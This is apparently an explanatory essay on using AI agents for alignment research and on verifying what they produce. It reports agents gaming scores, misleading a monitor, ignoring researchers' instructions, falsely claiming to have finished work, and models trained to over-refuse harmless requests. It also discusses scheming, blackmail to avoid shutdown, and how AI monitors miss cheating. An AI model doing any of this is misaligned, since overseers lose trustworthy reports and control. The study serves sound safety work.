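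Almost none of this carried over to three refusal tests that the teams' winners had not been tuned on. One score rose, two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

Part of the reason is that some methods made the model refuse too many harmless requests, as also happened in the week-long run on the GLM model. On one jailbreak benchmark, these methods closed 80% of the gap, while the methods that passed the check on refusals closed 29%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

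The agents had done the task they were given. People found the problem only because they had already thought to include harmless requests and other kinds of jailbreak in the tests. The researchers also found it hard to foresee which benchmark would lead to methods that generalise. A team therefore can't choose its measure once and then leave the agents to work for a month. Someone has to look at the first good results, ask how else a model could have achieved them, and add a test for that.

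### Two research questions without a score

Much alignment research has no ready-made score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work with "shadow evaluations". The researchers gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then had that paper's authors grade the result as if they were reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

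One question, from researchers at the British AI Security Institute, was about alignment: whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that developers could measure and adjust by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data, without knowing the right answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for GPUs, and web access for each question.

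The agents handled the engineering, including repairing crashed GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature and wrote complete papers. People intervened three times: to work around a bug in the agent software, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

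The authors still rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. The personality agent had picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each. It had also trained the model on text typical of each trait, so the measure may have been circular. The detector agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

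The original authors found both agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours and never changed course again, although 110 hours remained. Because each agent tried its most ambitious idea first and rejected ideas quickly, it ended up with its least interesting one.

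More criticism probably would not have fixed the papers. The agents' AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, such as the hand-picked traits. But the reviewers listed these faults among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance either. A rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, had most of the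 same problems. That agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses.

A safety team also doesn't always need work that meets the standard of a good conference paper. The personality agent found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely, which the original author considered significant. A team could collect findings like this without writing papers. It could also require an agent to stop and ask before dropping a main hypothesis. Kirgis and colleagues did not try this, but both agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, so a short conversation on the first day might have been more useful than everything the reviewers wrote later.

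### Newer models and research taste

Researchers often call the missing ability taste, meaning the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested the taste of newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model, working once as a single agent and once as a team, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper. It predicted whether each experiment would reach a threshold it had set, and ranked each paper's five experiments by how much they deserved pursuing. Other agents then ran all the experiments, regardless of rank.

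Of 415 proposals, AI judges rated 194 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Of the proposals the agents carried out, about two thirds built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. The larger models also tended to propose similar ideas. On one paper, all four began by checking the same argument in the same way, whether they worked alone or in teams.

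The agents were worse at choosing among their proposals than at producing them. Their first choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the first experiment the agent listed. The judges were themselves AI models, and two of the three were also among the models being tested, so they may value experiments differently from a safety team. Even so, the result suggests that it would be sensible for agents to propose many experiments and a person to choose among them. AI companies already seem to work roughly this way. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four leading developers relied on agents to set research agendas.

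*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' research ideas with those of whole research communities. Agents were given the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and produced more than 90,000 proposals. These resembled the papers people published in 2026 only 18% as closely as those papers resembled one another. The proposals matched the human papers on problems and motives far more often than on concrete approaches and plans, and using up to 17 times as many agents did not close the gap.

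Agreement with what a field later publishes is an imperfect standard, especially for alignment, where the field may be working on the wrong things. To check whether the agents had good ideas that people had missed, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the proposals that resembled no human paper lowest. The study covered four areas, none of them alignment, and its models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a safety team using the best available models might do better.

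Agents in the August experiment were very good at finding concrete approaches, probably because they got feedback, while the agents that Zhong and colleagues tested had to write a proposal without running anything. If so, agents will look much more capable once somebody has built a good way to measure progress, and the team's own time is best spent building such measures.

Better measures of research judgement itself would help too. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the British AI Security Institute's research agenda, asks for a benchmark of research advice and for researchers to show that scores on it do not simply rise with general progress in AI. Otherwise a better score might show only that the model had become more capable, not that its advice had become more trustworthy.

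### Failures that no benchmark covers

Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they first appear in the most advanced models. Others were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a benchmark, but could become dangerous in stronger ones. A safety team inside a leading company would most want to catch these failures, and its members may be the first people able to see them.

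Rare failures are hard to measure even when people know about them. The benchmarks in the August experiment had about 200 test examples on average. If a model does something terrible once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 200 conversations will miss it 98% of the time. The team would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and many more to tell whether a repair had worked. The selection rules also favoured common failures. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 0.9 out of 1, because agents need room to improve. A model that fails once in a thousand answers would usually score well above that.

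Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. Testing for them takes many long runs, so agents can't try hundreds of fixes in a weekend. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research would progress more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

Researchers can sometimes build a stand-in for a failure they can't yet observe. For example, future models may do work too complicated for people to follow and hide mistakes in it. AISI suggests tests in which the judge doesn't see everything the model does. This gives a present-day judge a similar handicap, so researchers can measure which methods of supervision still work. A person has to decide whether hiding some actions is a good enough imitation of work that people can't understand.

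### From a worry to a question agents can work on

Suppose someone on the team worries that the company's next model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. Before agents can run an experiment on this, people have to make at least six decisions.

1. They decide which behaviour to study. "Behaves well" could mean anything from not flattering users to not sabotaging code. The team picks false reports, in which the model says its code passed tests that it never ran. The team's own agents report results in the same way, and a log shows whether the tests ran, so scoring needs little judgement.
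2. They decide what counts as suspecting a test. They could search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the situations that prompt such remarks may also be more tempting. So they have agents write pairs of coding tasks that differ only in their clues. One version has placeholder names and suspiciously tidy files, and the other looks like ordinary work.
3. They decide how large a difference matters. The measure is the rate of false reports on the realistic tasks minus the rate on the test-like ones. With 200 runs of each, rates of 6% and 2% give a gap of 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 4. With 1,000 runs of each, the margin shrinks to about 1.7. The team decides that a gap of 2 points would be serious and pays for the larger experiment.
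4. They decide whether the realistic tasks are convincing. If the model sees through both versions, the gap will be zero and the worry will remain. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues had an AI judge rate each conversation for signs that the model suspected an evaluation, and they rejected any method that clearly raised this rating. The team can borrow the rating, but a judge that reads only the transcript will miss suspicions the model doesn't write down. Someone should also compare the tasks with records of real use.
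5. They decide what agents may optimise. The gap would be a terrible score, because a model that lies 6% of the time in both versions has a gap of zero. The team asks agents to reduce false reports on the realistic tasks, and rejects any method that increases the gap or the signs of suspicion.
6. They decide what to keep hidden. The team reserves some kinds of clue, and a different type of work such as data analysis, for a final test.

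The team can now test the worry by measuring whether the model falsely reports success at least 2 percentage points more often on coding tasks it does not seem to recognise as tests than on matched tasks with obvious signs of a test.

Agents can help with all of these decisions by suggesting other behaviours, drafting the pairs of tasks and looking for flaws in the design. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers were already good at finding flaws. But the agents misjudged which flaws were fatal, so for now a member of the team should make that judgement before the agents spend a week on the experiment.

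## Checking what the agents produce

After the agents finish their week of work, the team has to find out which results are true. A single run of the August experiment produced roughly 150 scored methods in at most two days. More chips and more agents would raise that number without giving people more time to check the methods. Anthropic suggested after the April experiment that evaluation could replace the supply of good ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

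Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them themselves. But they expect the agents' ideas to become much harder to verify if developers reward agents only for results. A small team's capacity therefore depends on how many checks it can leave to software and on what those checks miss.

### The proposal and the code

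Reading the proposal is the quickest check that involves a person. Chen and colleagues had the agents write mini-papers in the August experiment partly for this purpose, since nobody could rerun so many methods to check them. They don't report how long people spent on any check, but someone who knows the subject could probably read a mini-paper in 20 minutes. That is enough time to notice that a method has already failed elsewhere, or that it treats only a symptom of the fault.

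Good writing used to be some evidence of careful work, because both took effort. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that AI has ended this connection and that reviewers of scientific papers should mostly disregard the prose. The agents' mini-papers can also be hard to read. For example, the human researcher with the best idea on deception called it "consistency training for honesty under pressure". The agents' winning method is based on the same idea, but its title begins "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing".

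A proposal can also misdescribe the program, so the next check compares the two. In August, the AI monitor that did this also rejected papers that left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Its approval covered only the exact code it had read, so any later edit required a new approval. Using the monitor takes almost no human time, whereas a person might need an hour or more to compare a complicated program with its description.

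The programs get more complicated over the course of a run. A Claude model graded the complexity of each August method from 1 to 100, and the grades rose for every failure. Later methods also performed better, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones had little or no advantage. A team could probably save its reviewers a lot of time, and lose little performance, by telling its agents to keep their methods simple.

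### Hidden tests

Hidden tests catch methods that work only on the tests the agents were trying to score well on. Most of the human work comes at the start. Checking 25 examples and 25 model answers, as Chen and colleagues did for each benchmark, takes a little under two hours at two minutes an item. After that, the benchmark can test any number of methods. In August, the hidden data was stored under a separate user account that the agents' processes had no permission to read.

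In the April experiment, such a test failed to expose shortcuts. On the mathematics and coding tasks, agents found patterns in the data that revealed many of the answers, so they could score well without making any progress on weak-to-strong supervision. Wen and colleagues had kept back a set of different, mostly harder problems, but these contained the same patterns, so the shortcuts still worked. A hidden test needs to come from a different source than the original data, or it may contain the same patterns.

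Agents also cheated in other ways. Some trained many copies of a model with different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best, some recovered a few hidden answers from the scoring server, and some obtained the coding answers without using either the teacher or the student. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one method, the agents found another. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries produced by cheating. Wen and colleagues list the kinds of cheating but don't report how often it occurred.

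### What the logs contained

The August experiment does have a rate, because Chen and colleagues had AI models search the log of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning. The logs are too long for a model to read at once, so a Claude model reads each log in equal pieces, gives each piece a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and condenses its summaries layer by layer into one. One piece scoring 4 or more is enough to flag the log, even if the attempt failed or the agent later gave it up. A stronger model then reads the whole flagged log to confirm.

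This search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent reran the same model hoping to score higher by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed proposals. Some cases belong to more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

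The figure covers only the cheating that an AI monitor noticed. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, but that a more determined agent might. To find out how much the monitor misses, people have to read a random sample of the logs it passed. If they read 30 and find no cheating, the true rate among the passed logs could still be almost 10%, because at that rate a sample of 30 would contain no cheating 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 2% requires reading about 150 logs and finding no cheating. Following up the flagged logs is much less work, since at the August rate the monitor would flag about four for every 150 methods.

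### Reruns and expert review

Lucky scores are the easiest problem to fix. Suppose a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of ten runs will then score about 4.6 points (1.54 standard deviations) above the method's true level. One new run removes this advantage, as long as the team commits in advance to using its result. In the August setting, a rerun would take about half an hour of training on one chip and a few minutes of a person's time. The team should rerun every method near the top of the leaderboard anyway, since the highest honest scores are also partly due to luck.

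Rerunning the code repeats any mistake in the code or the measure. A harder but more informative check is to have a separate agent rebuild the method from the mini-paper alone and see whether the result holds. If it doesn't, either the mini-paper omits something or the original code contains an error.

Expert review is the check most likely to reveal that an experiment measured the wrong thing or that the conclusion doesn't follow from the results. The experts in the shadow evaluations found both kinds of fault in papers whose code ran without problems. Expert review also takes the most expert time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers, nearly all from *Nature Communications*. The 109 assessments took 469 hours, about 4.3 hours each, even though the scientists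 were mainly judging existing criticisms.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Anthropic's researchers built their checks around problems with a good metric. Arcadia Impact's alignment team tried a wider range of tasks with its own automated researchers and reported three in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). In each run, four to six Claude agents submitted findings as pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review. Each submission was scored on a hidden measure and ranked on a leaderboard. A run usually lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

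The team had trouble telling from all this material whether a run had gone well. Its most useful tool was the check-in. Partway through a run, the researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without competition. Another model then rated from 0 to 100 how well the agent's stated goal and actual behaviour matched what the researchers wanted. Agents can lie in a check-in, but their answers were surprisingly frank.

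In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together, so that it could fill in the missing members of a bundle from the others. The score was the model's accuracy on hidden examples, provided it stayed coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

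The check-ins revealed problems that the researcher had missed, though none spoiled the run as a whole. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public measure was uninformative and begun optimising against the hidden one. A third had concluded that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, hoping one would score well by chance. It said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. Arcadia's team suspects that people who already have an impression of a run ask their AI tools to look for what they expect to find.

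In the second run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on, and make it survive further training without damaging the model's abilities. This run was the best of the three, apparently because of a mistake in the scoring that let the first submissions reach the top of the scale. Unable to raise their scores, the agents designed harder tests for themselves, improved their methods against those tests, and eventually found a way to make the backdoor last. They did much the same when the team repeated the run with one fewer agent.

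Arcadia's researchers think the agents could pursue the purpose of the task because they no longer had a number to optimize. This is plausible, but the task also differed from the others in ways that might explain the result. Even if they are right, a team could not rely on removing the number, because agents that choose their own tests may choose bad ones, so someone has to check the tests as well.

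That checking was harder than it should have been because the agents' writing became steadily less readable. For example, one agent wrote that a late submission "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". Arcadia's team says this happens in every run. By then the agents are deep in the work and use terms that make little sense to anyone else.

In the third run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that the AI safety community has been "parasitised by Claude", meaning that researchers pick up Claude's opinions by talking to it. AI judges scored the post. The agents soon noticed that the judges were inconsistent, giving the same text 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. They began resubmitting identical text repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed.

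The researchers told the agents to stop this and try something new. The agents made somewhat larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement, and went back to resubmitting. The researchers then changed the scoring formula, and later supplied a draft one of them had written independently. Each time, the agents tested whether this would help their score, decided it wouldn't, and went on resubmitting. Their first instruction had been to maximise the score, and they consistently put it above later requests to do good research.

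A second attempt with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions ended the same way. The researcher judged it a complete failure, but this time the check-ins revealed good work the researcher had missed. One agent, restarted with an empty memory, had begun collecting data from an online alignment research forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score.

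Arcadia's team concedes that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behaviour, since the agents could have inferred that misrepresentation was acceptable. The scoring also encouraged it. A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* suggested giving agents written criteria and showing numerical scores only to their supervisors. That would reduce the incentive to misrepresent, but people would have to read more to judge progress.

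### When reviewers fall behind

Software companies have already faced this problem on a larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests with AI. The engineers reached the target after ten months. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

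The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310, so the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number without one roughly quadrupled. That two-thirds increase in commented reviews was only slightly faster than the growth in the number of reviewers, so each reviewer seems to have had a nearly fixed amount of careful attention to give.

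So far, this does not seem to have hurt the company much. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise among individual developers' pull requests after they started using AI. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and do not capture how hard the code will be to maintain. A safety team has less reason to be reassured, because faulty software often crashes or annoys a customer, whereas a faulty alignment result may cause no visible trouble until the company relies on it.

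Reviewers in a hurry are also prone to automation bias, which *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) defines as excessive trust in automated output, often to save mental effort. People accept wrong advice and overlook problems the machine didn't point out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on what increases or reduces this bias. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. People rely on the AI less if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation.

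Reviewers can also be too suspicious of AI work. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* describes experiments in which evaluators preferred identical texts when they were labelled as written by a person. A team that has caught its agents cheating may start to dismiss sound work, much as Arcadia's researcher dismissed the whole last run.

### Two hundred hours of review

Suppose a safety team has 20 people who can each spend 10 hours a week checking results, which gives it 200 hours. One run like those in August gives them 150 methods. If each takes two hours to check, they need 300 hours. The ratio that matters is

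load = (methods × hours per method) / (people × review hours per person)

The load here is 1.5, and any load above 1 produces a backlog. If the team starts one such run a week, it will be two weeks behind after a month. The team would need 16 weeks to check the 1,601 methods from the August experiment.

Most of those methods don't need a person's attention, because nobody will use them. The team could read the top ten and a random 40 of the others in 100 hours. A flaw that affects 30 of the other 140 methods will almost certainly appear in that sample. If only four are flawed, about the August rate of cheating, the sample has a 26% chance of missing all of them. That is tolerable as long as the flawed methods stay near the bottom of the leaderboard. Sampling also loses good ideas, since the team usually won't read a sound method that scored badly because of a programming error.

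An AI reviewer can read all 150 methods. If it flags 30 and a person spends two hours on each, the team needs 60 hours. Evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests the AI's reviews would be useful. The scientists found 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper, but more of the AI's correct criticisms concerned something important. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports trials at two computer science conferences that year, in which 35.4% of theory-paper authors said the AI had found gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

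The danger is that AI reviewers miss problems, and people will tend to assume that a method without a flag is sound. In a study by Kim and colleagues, three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the specific criticisms that human reviewers made. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might hope, because they often repeat each other. Their criticisms overlapped in 21% of comparisons between two AI reviewers, compared with about 3% between two humans. Blind spots may overlap even more when the reviewer runs on the same model as the researcher. The study covered natural science papers and used models that are now several generations old, so the exact figures will have changed. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), it is still unknown whether human reviewers catch an AI's mistakes or pass them on.

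Mini-papers make each method faster to check. If a clear description halves the time per check to one hour, 150 methods take 150 hours, and the team can keep up. But the reviewer may check the description instead of the work. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns of a similar problem in software. If an AI agent links a proposed change to the wrong problem report and somebody accepts the link without checking it, later stages of the review will produce flawed summaries and choose unsuitable reviewers. Reviewers could guard against relying too much on the description by reading some of the trained model's answers, and writing down what they think of them, before they read the agent's explanation.

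A sensible plan would combine these measures, for example like this:

| Work for the week | Methods | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mini-paper | 150 | ⅓ | 50 |
| Investigate what the AI reviewer flagged | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Check a random sample of methods without a flag | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Full expert review of the leading methods | 10 | 6 | 60 |

This comes to 180 hours and leaves 20 for reruns and repairs to the tests. A busy team would probably drop the random sample first, since most weeks it will find nothing. But without it, the team can't tell how much the AI reviewer misses. Twenty clean results in one week are still consistent with a serious error rate of up to 14% among the unflagged methods. After ten such weeks the limit is about 1.5%, provided the agents and their tasks haven't changed much.

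All of these figures depend on reviewers recognising an error when they look closely at it. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that reviewers would not recognise, which could appear in many results at once.

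## Combining many results into one judgement of safety

Suppose the reviewers do their work well, and after six months the team has 200 results that it has good reason to believe. The company wants to know whether its next model is safe to deploy, and no single result is enough to tell. Someone has to combine the results into an overall safety assessment. This could be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a risk report, or the opinion of one person who has read everything.

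Bowkis and colleagues want the assessment to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a team gives each of a hundred models a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them should turn out to be scheming. If the new model will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next model.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a case in which nobody sabotages this process and the research looks good, but the assessment is confidently wrong. They set aside sabotage by a scheming agent, and also the case in which people and agents fail to find a way to align the next model but at least know that they have failed.

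### The argument

The first premise is that researchers can measure alignment only through proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. But the company needs to know how the new model will act when it could do serious harm.

Someone therefore has to judge what the proxies show about the new model. The second premise is that people make this judgement badly, and in ways that extra care would not fix. Bowkis and colleagues support it with an example from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the aether, a medium they thought carried light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. The example shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades. It is weaker evidence that alignment researchers are wrong about any particular proxy, and the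 paper does not measure how often they are.

The third premise is that people will find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research. The fourth is that deployment offers no safe chance to correct a mistake. Physicists were able to abandon the mistaken theory of the aether because they could keep testing their ideas. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why alignment is different. Developers who want an AI that makes money could let it trade with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, and then run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback but carries more risk, though a company could survive a failure even at the last step. In alignment, the safe feedback is indirect, such as whether the work looks good to human judges, and the direct test would be to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

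A commenter on Griffin's note replied that AI has so far improved quickly but continuously, and that the gaps between releases are getting smaller. Continuous improvement would help if misbehaviour also grew gradually, because the company would see a mild form of it first. It helps less with scheming, since a scheming model has reason to behave well until it could gain something by misbehaving.

If all four premises hold, agents have to make these judgements well the first time. Training them on human approval can't achieve this, because for such tasks approval doesn't show that the answer is right.

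### Why people might miss an agent's errors

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the third premise. The most convincing is optimisation pressure. Suppose an agent makes ten kinds of mistake and reviewers can recognise eight of them. Training on the reviewers' approval gradually removes those eight and leaves the other two. The research then contains fewer errors, but the reviewers can't recognise any that remain, so a clean review is very little evidence that the research is correct.

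Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not think of. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model under study. A reviewer who thinks to look at file names can fix this in seconds. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the model under study could recognise a test by its style, which few reviewers would check.

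Agents also share weights, training data and training methods, so they are likely to make the same mistakes across the whole body of research. They produce far more papers than people do, which makes it more likely that connections between papers will go unnoticed. Some evidence already suggests that AI work is less varied. AI reviewers make overlapping criticisms, and in the August experiment Chen and colleagues saw agents settle on the same few approaches. But human alignment researchers' errors are not independent either, because they are a small group who read one another's work.

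The fifth reason is that a solution for superintelligence might depend on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because the concepts are unfamiliar. Even a patient reviewer could not find an error in them. This reason is the most speculative of the five and hardly applies to present research.

Current models do produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show how readily models misrepresent results under pressure, but not that people would miss it, because anyone who knows a task is impossible can see that a claim to have finished it is false.

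The problem would get worse if agents began to design the measures as well. A flaw in one paper misleads the people who rely on it, but a flaw in a measure affects every method that agents optimise against that measure. This happened in the jailbreak runs, where high scores did not carry over to other tests even though people had chosen the benchmarks.

### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper in it is right. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that the next model is scheming. Its agents then produce ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the team can multiply the ten ratios to get odds of 1,024 to 1 against scheming, or about a 0.1% chance that the model is scheming.

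Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. Bowkis and colleagues mention the persona selection model, which explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If the theory has a 20% chance of being false, and the papers show nothing when it is false, the calculation changes:

P(scheming) = 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

The risk is about 10%, a hundred times the first estimate, although no paper contains an error. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the theory is false, in which case the team knows no more than it did at the start. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave the risk at about 10%.

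Other kinds of evidence would help much more. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 20% chance of being false, the risk would be about 3%. The team could also study the assumption itself. An experiment that cut its chance of being false from 20% to 5% would lower the risk to about 2.6%, which the team could not achieve by adding any number of papers of the old kind.

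This calculation supposes that the ten results don't change the team's belief in the assumption, but often they should. Suppose that when the model can't tell it is being tested, it passes each test 80% of the time if it is not scheming and 40% of the time if it is. If it can tell, it passes 95% of the time either way. Ten passes are then a reason to suspect that the model recognises the tests, and the risk of scheming is about 37%. If a failed assumption instead made the tests noisy, so that any model passed 60% of the time, ten passes would suggest that the assumption was sound, and the risk would be only 1.5%. The team therefore needs to know both how likely the assumption is to be false and what its results would look like if it were.

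In practice, the team has to work out for itself which assumptions the papers share. Two papers that use the same tool for examining a model's internals are obviously connected, but other connections are harder to see. Some exist only across a whole group of papers, with no link between any two of them. Connections can also appear suddenly, as when the next model learns to manipulate its own training and every paper that ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

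The team could avoid much of this by relying on only a few key papers. But if an agent chooses them, the team has to trust the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

People who know that agents' work contains hidden errors will probably trust it less. If the team counts each paper as evidence of 1.2 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, the ten papers leave a 14% risk. This is safer, but it makes ten papers from agents worth less than three trustworthy ones, so much of the gain from automation disappears. Discounting also fails as the number of papers grows. A hundred papers at 1.2 to 1 would put the calculated risk at about one in 80 million, even if they all shared the assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. The team has to limit how much the whole batch can count as evidence, which discounting each paper separately doesn't do.

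### Repairing a fault and certifying a model

How much of the argument applies depends on the team's goal. When the team is repairing a known fault, such as lying under pressure, the proxy problem still exists, since the winning method for deception did much better on the benchmarks than in the audit. Optimisation pressure also applies, because agents keep whatever raises the benchmark score.

The rest of the argument is much weaker for repairs. A person can read the model's answer and see that it is false, so the judgement is not especially hard to supervise, and there are only a few results to combine. If the model still lies after release, users will notice and the company can train it again. Rare but very harmful faults are an exception, because the first case anyone notices may already be a disaster.

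Certifying that a system more capable than its judges is not scheming is a very different task, and all four premises apply to it. A scheming model would deliberately do well on most tests. People may not understand its work, and wrongly certifying it could put it in a position where nobody can correct it.

Much of a small team's work falls between these two cases. To make the handoff in Greenblatt's Plan D, the team would have to certify an AI that does alignment research roughly as well as its own members do. Leike (2026), now at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that this is the only AI that people themselves need to certify, because it could then take over the work of aligning a superintelligence. He thinks people can check such an AI because its work is in their own field.

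He also thinks progress on current models makes this realistic. In early 2025, he was worried enough about models being dishonest and cheating on tests to write an internal memo. That year, Anthropic found that fairly simple changes to the training data worked well. Harmful acts by models working as agents, such as blackmail to avoid being shut down, fell to almost zero in the company's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

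The main measure behind this optimism is automated auditing, which relies on the assumption that models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. Leike's colleagues checked this by examining the model's internals to estimate how much awareness of being tested affected the results. They also removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious of being tested, and the final model was less suspicious and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that such awareness has had only a small effect compared with the overall improvement. This is the right kind of experiment for the problem of the ten papers because it tests the shared assumption instead of adding another result that depends on it.

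The shadow evaluations also give his argument some support, since the experts could tell what was wrong with the agents' papers. But nobody had trained those agents to satisfy these particular experts, and such training might remove the obvious faults first.

Leike accepts that agents may lack research taste. To work around this, he suggests that agents could try many ideas, people could filter the findings, and agents could then replicate the most interesting ones many times. A reader of his post objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this protection is lost if one model does most of the research. Replication by copies of the same model would remove results due to chance, but a shared misjudgement would recur in every replication. The reader added that these judgements occur throughout the work, for example in deciding what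 to plot and which patterns to report, so a team can't check them as a separate step.

The objection seems right about replication. It does less damage to the rest of Leike's case, because a team can use models from several developers and have people examine the most important experiments. These checks only help while people can follow the agents' work. Leike says that once models do things people don't understand, alignment would feel like improving the score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He considers that problem unsolved.

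### Training on questions that people can grade

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for judgements that people make badly. One is to train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill generalising to harder ones. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably grade such designs, so they train the agent to predict the known results of existing honesty tests. An agent that becomes good at this may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do.

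The agent may also have learned only what the existing tests measure. If those tests fail to detect dishonesty, an agent that predicts their results perfectly will fail to detect it too. The developers can't check whether the skill has carried over, because that would require grading the experiment designs. They would need either a theory that predicts how training generalises or a better way to judge the difficult task. Models have already become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but this is weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly, because people can judge writing fairly reliably.

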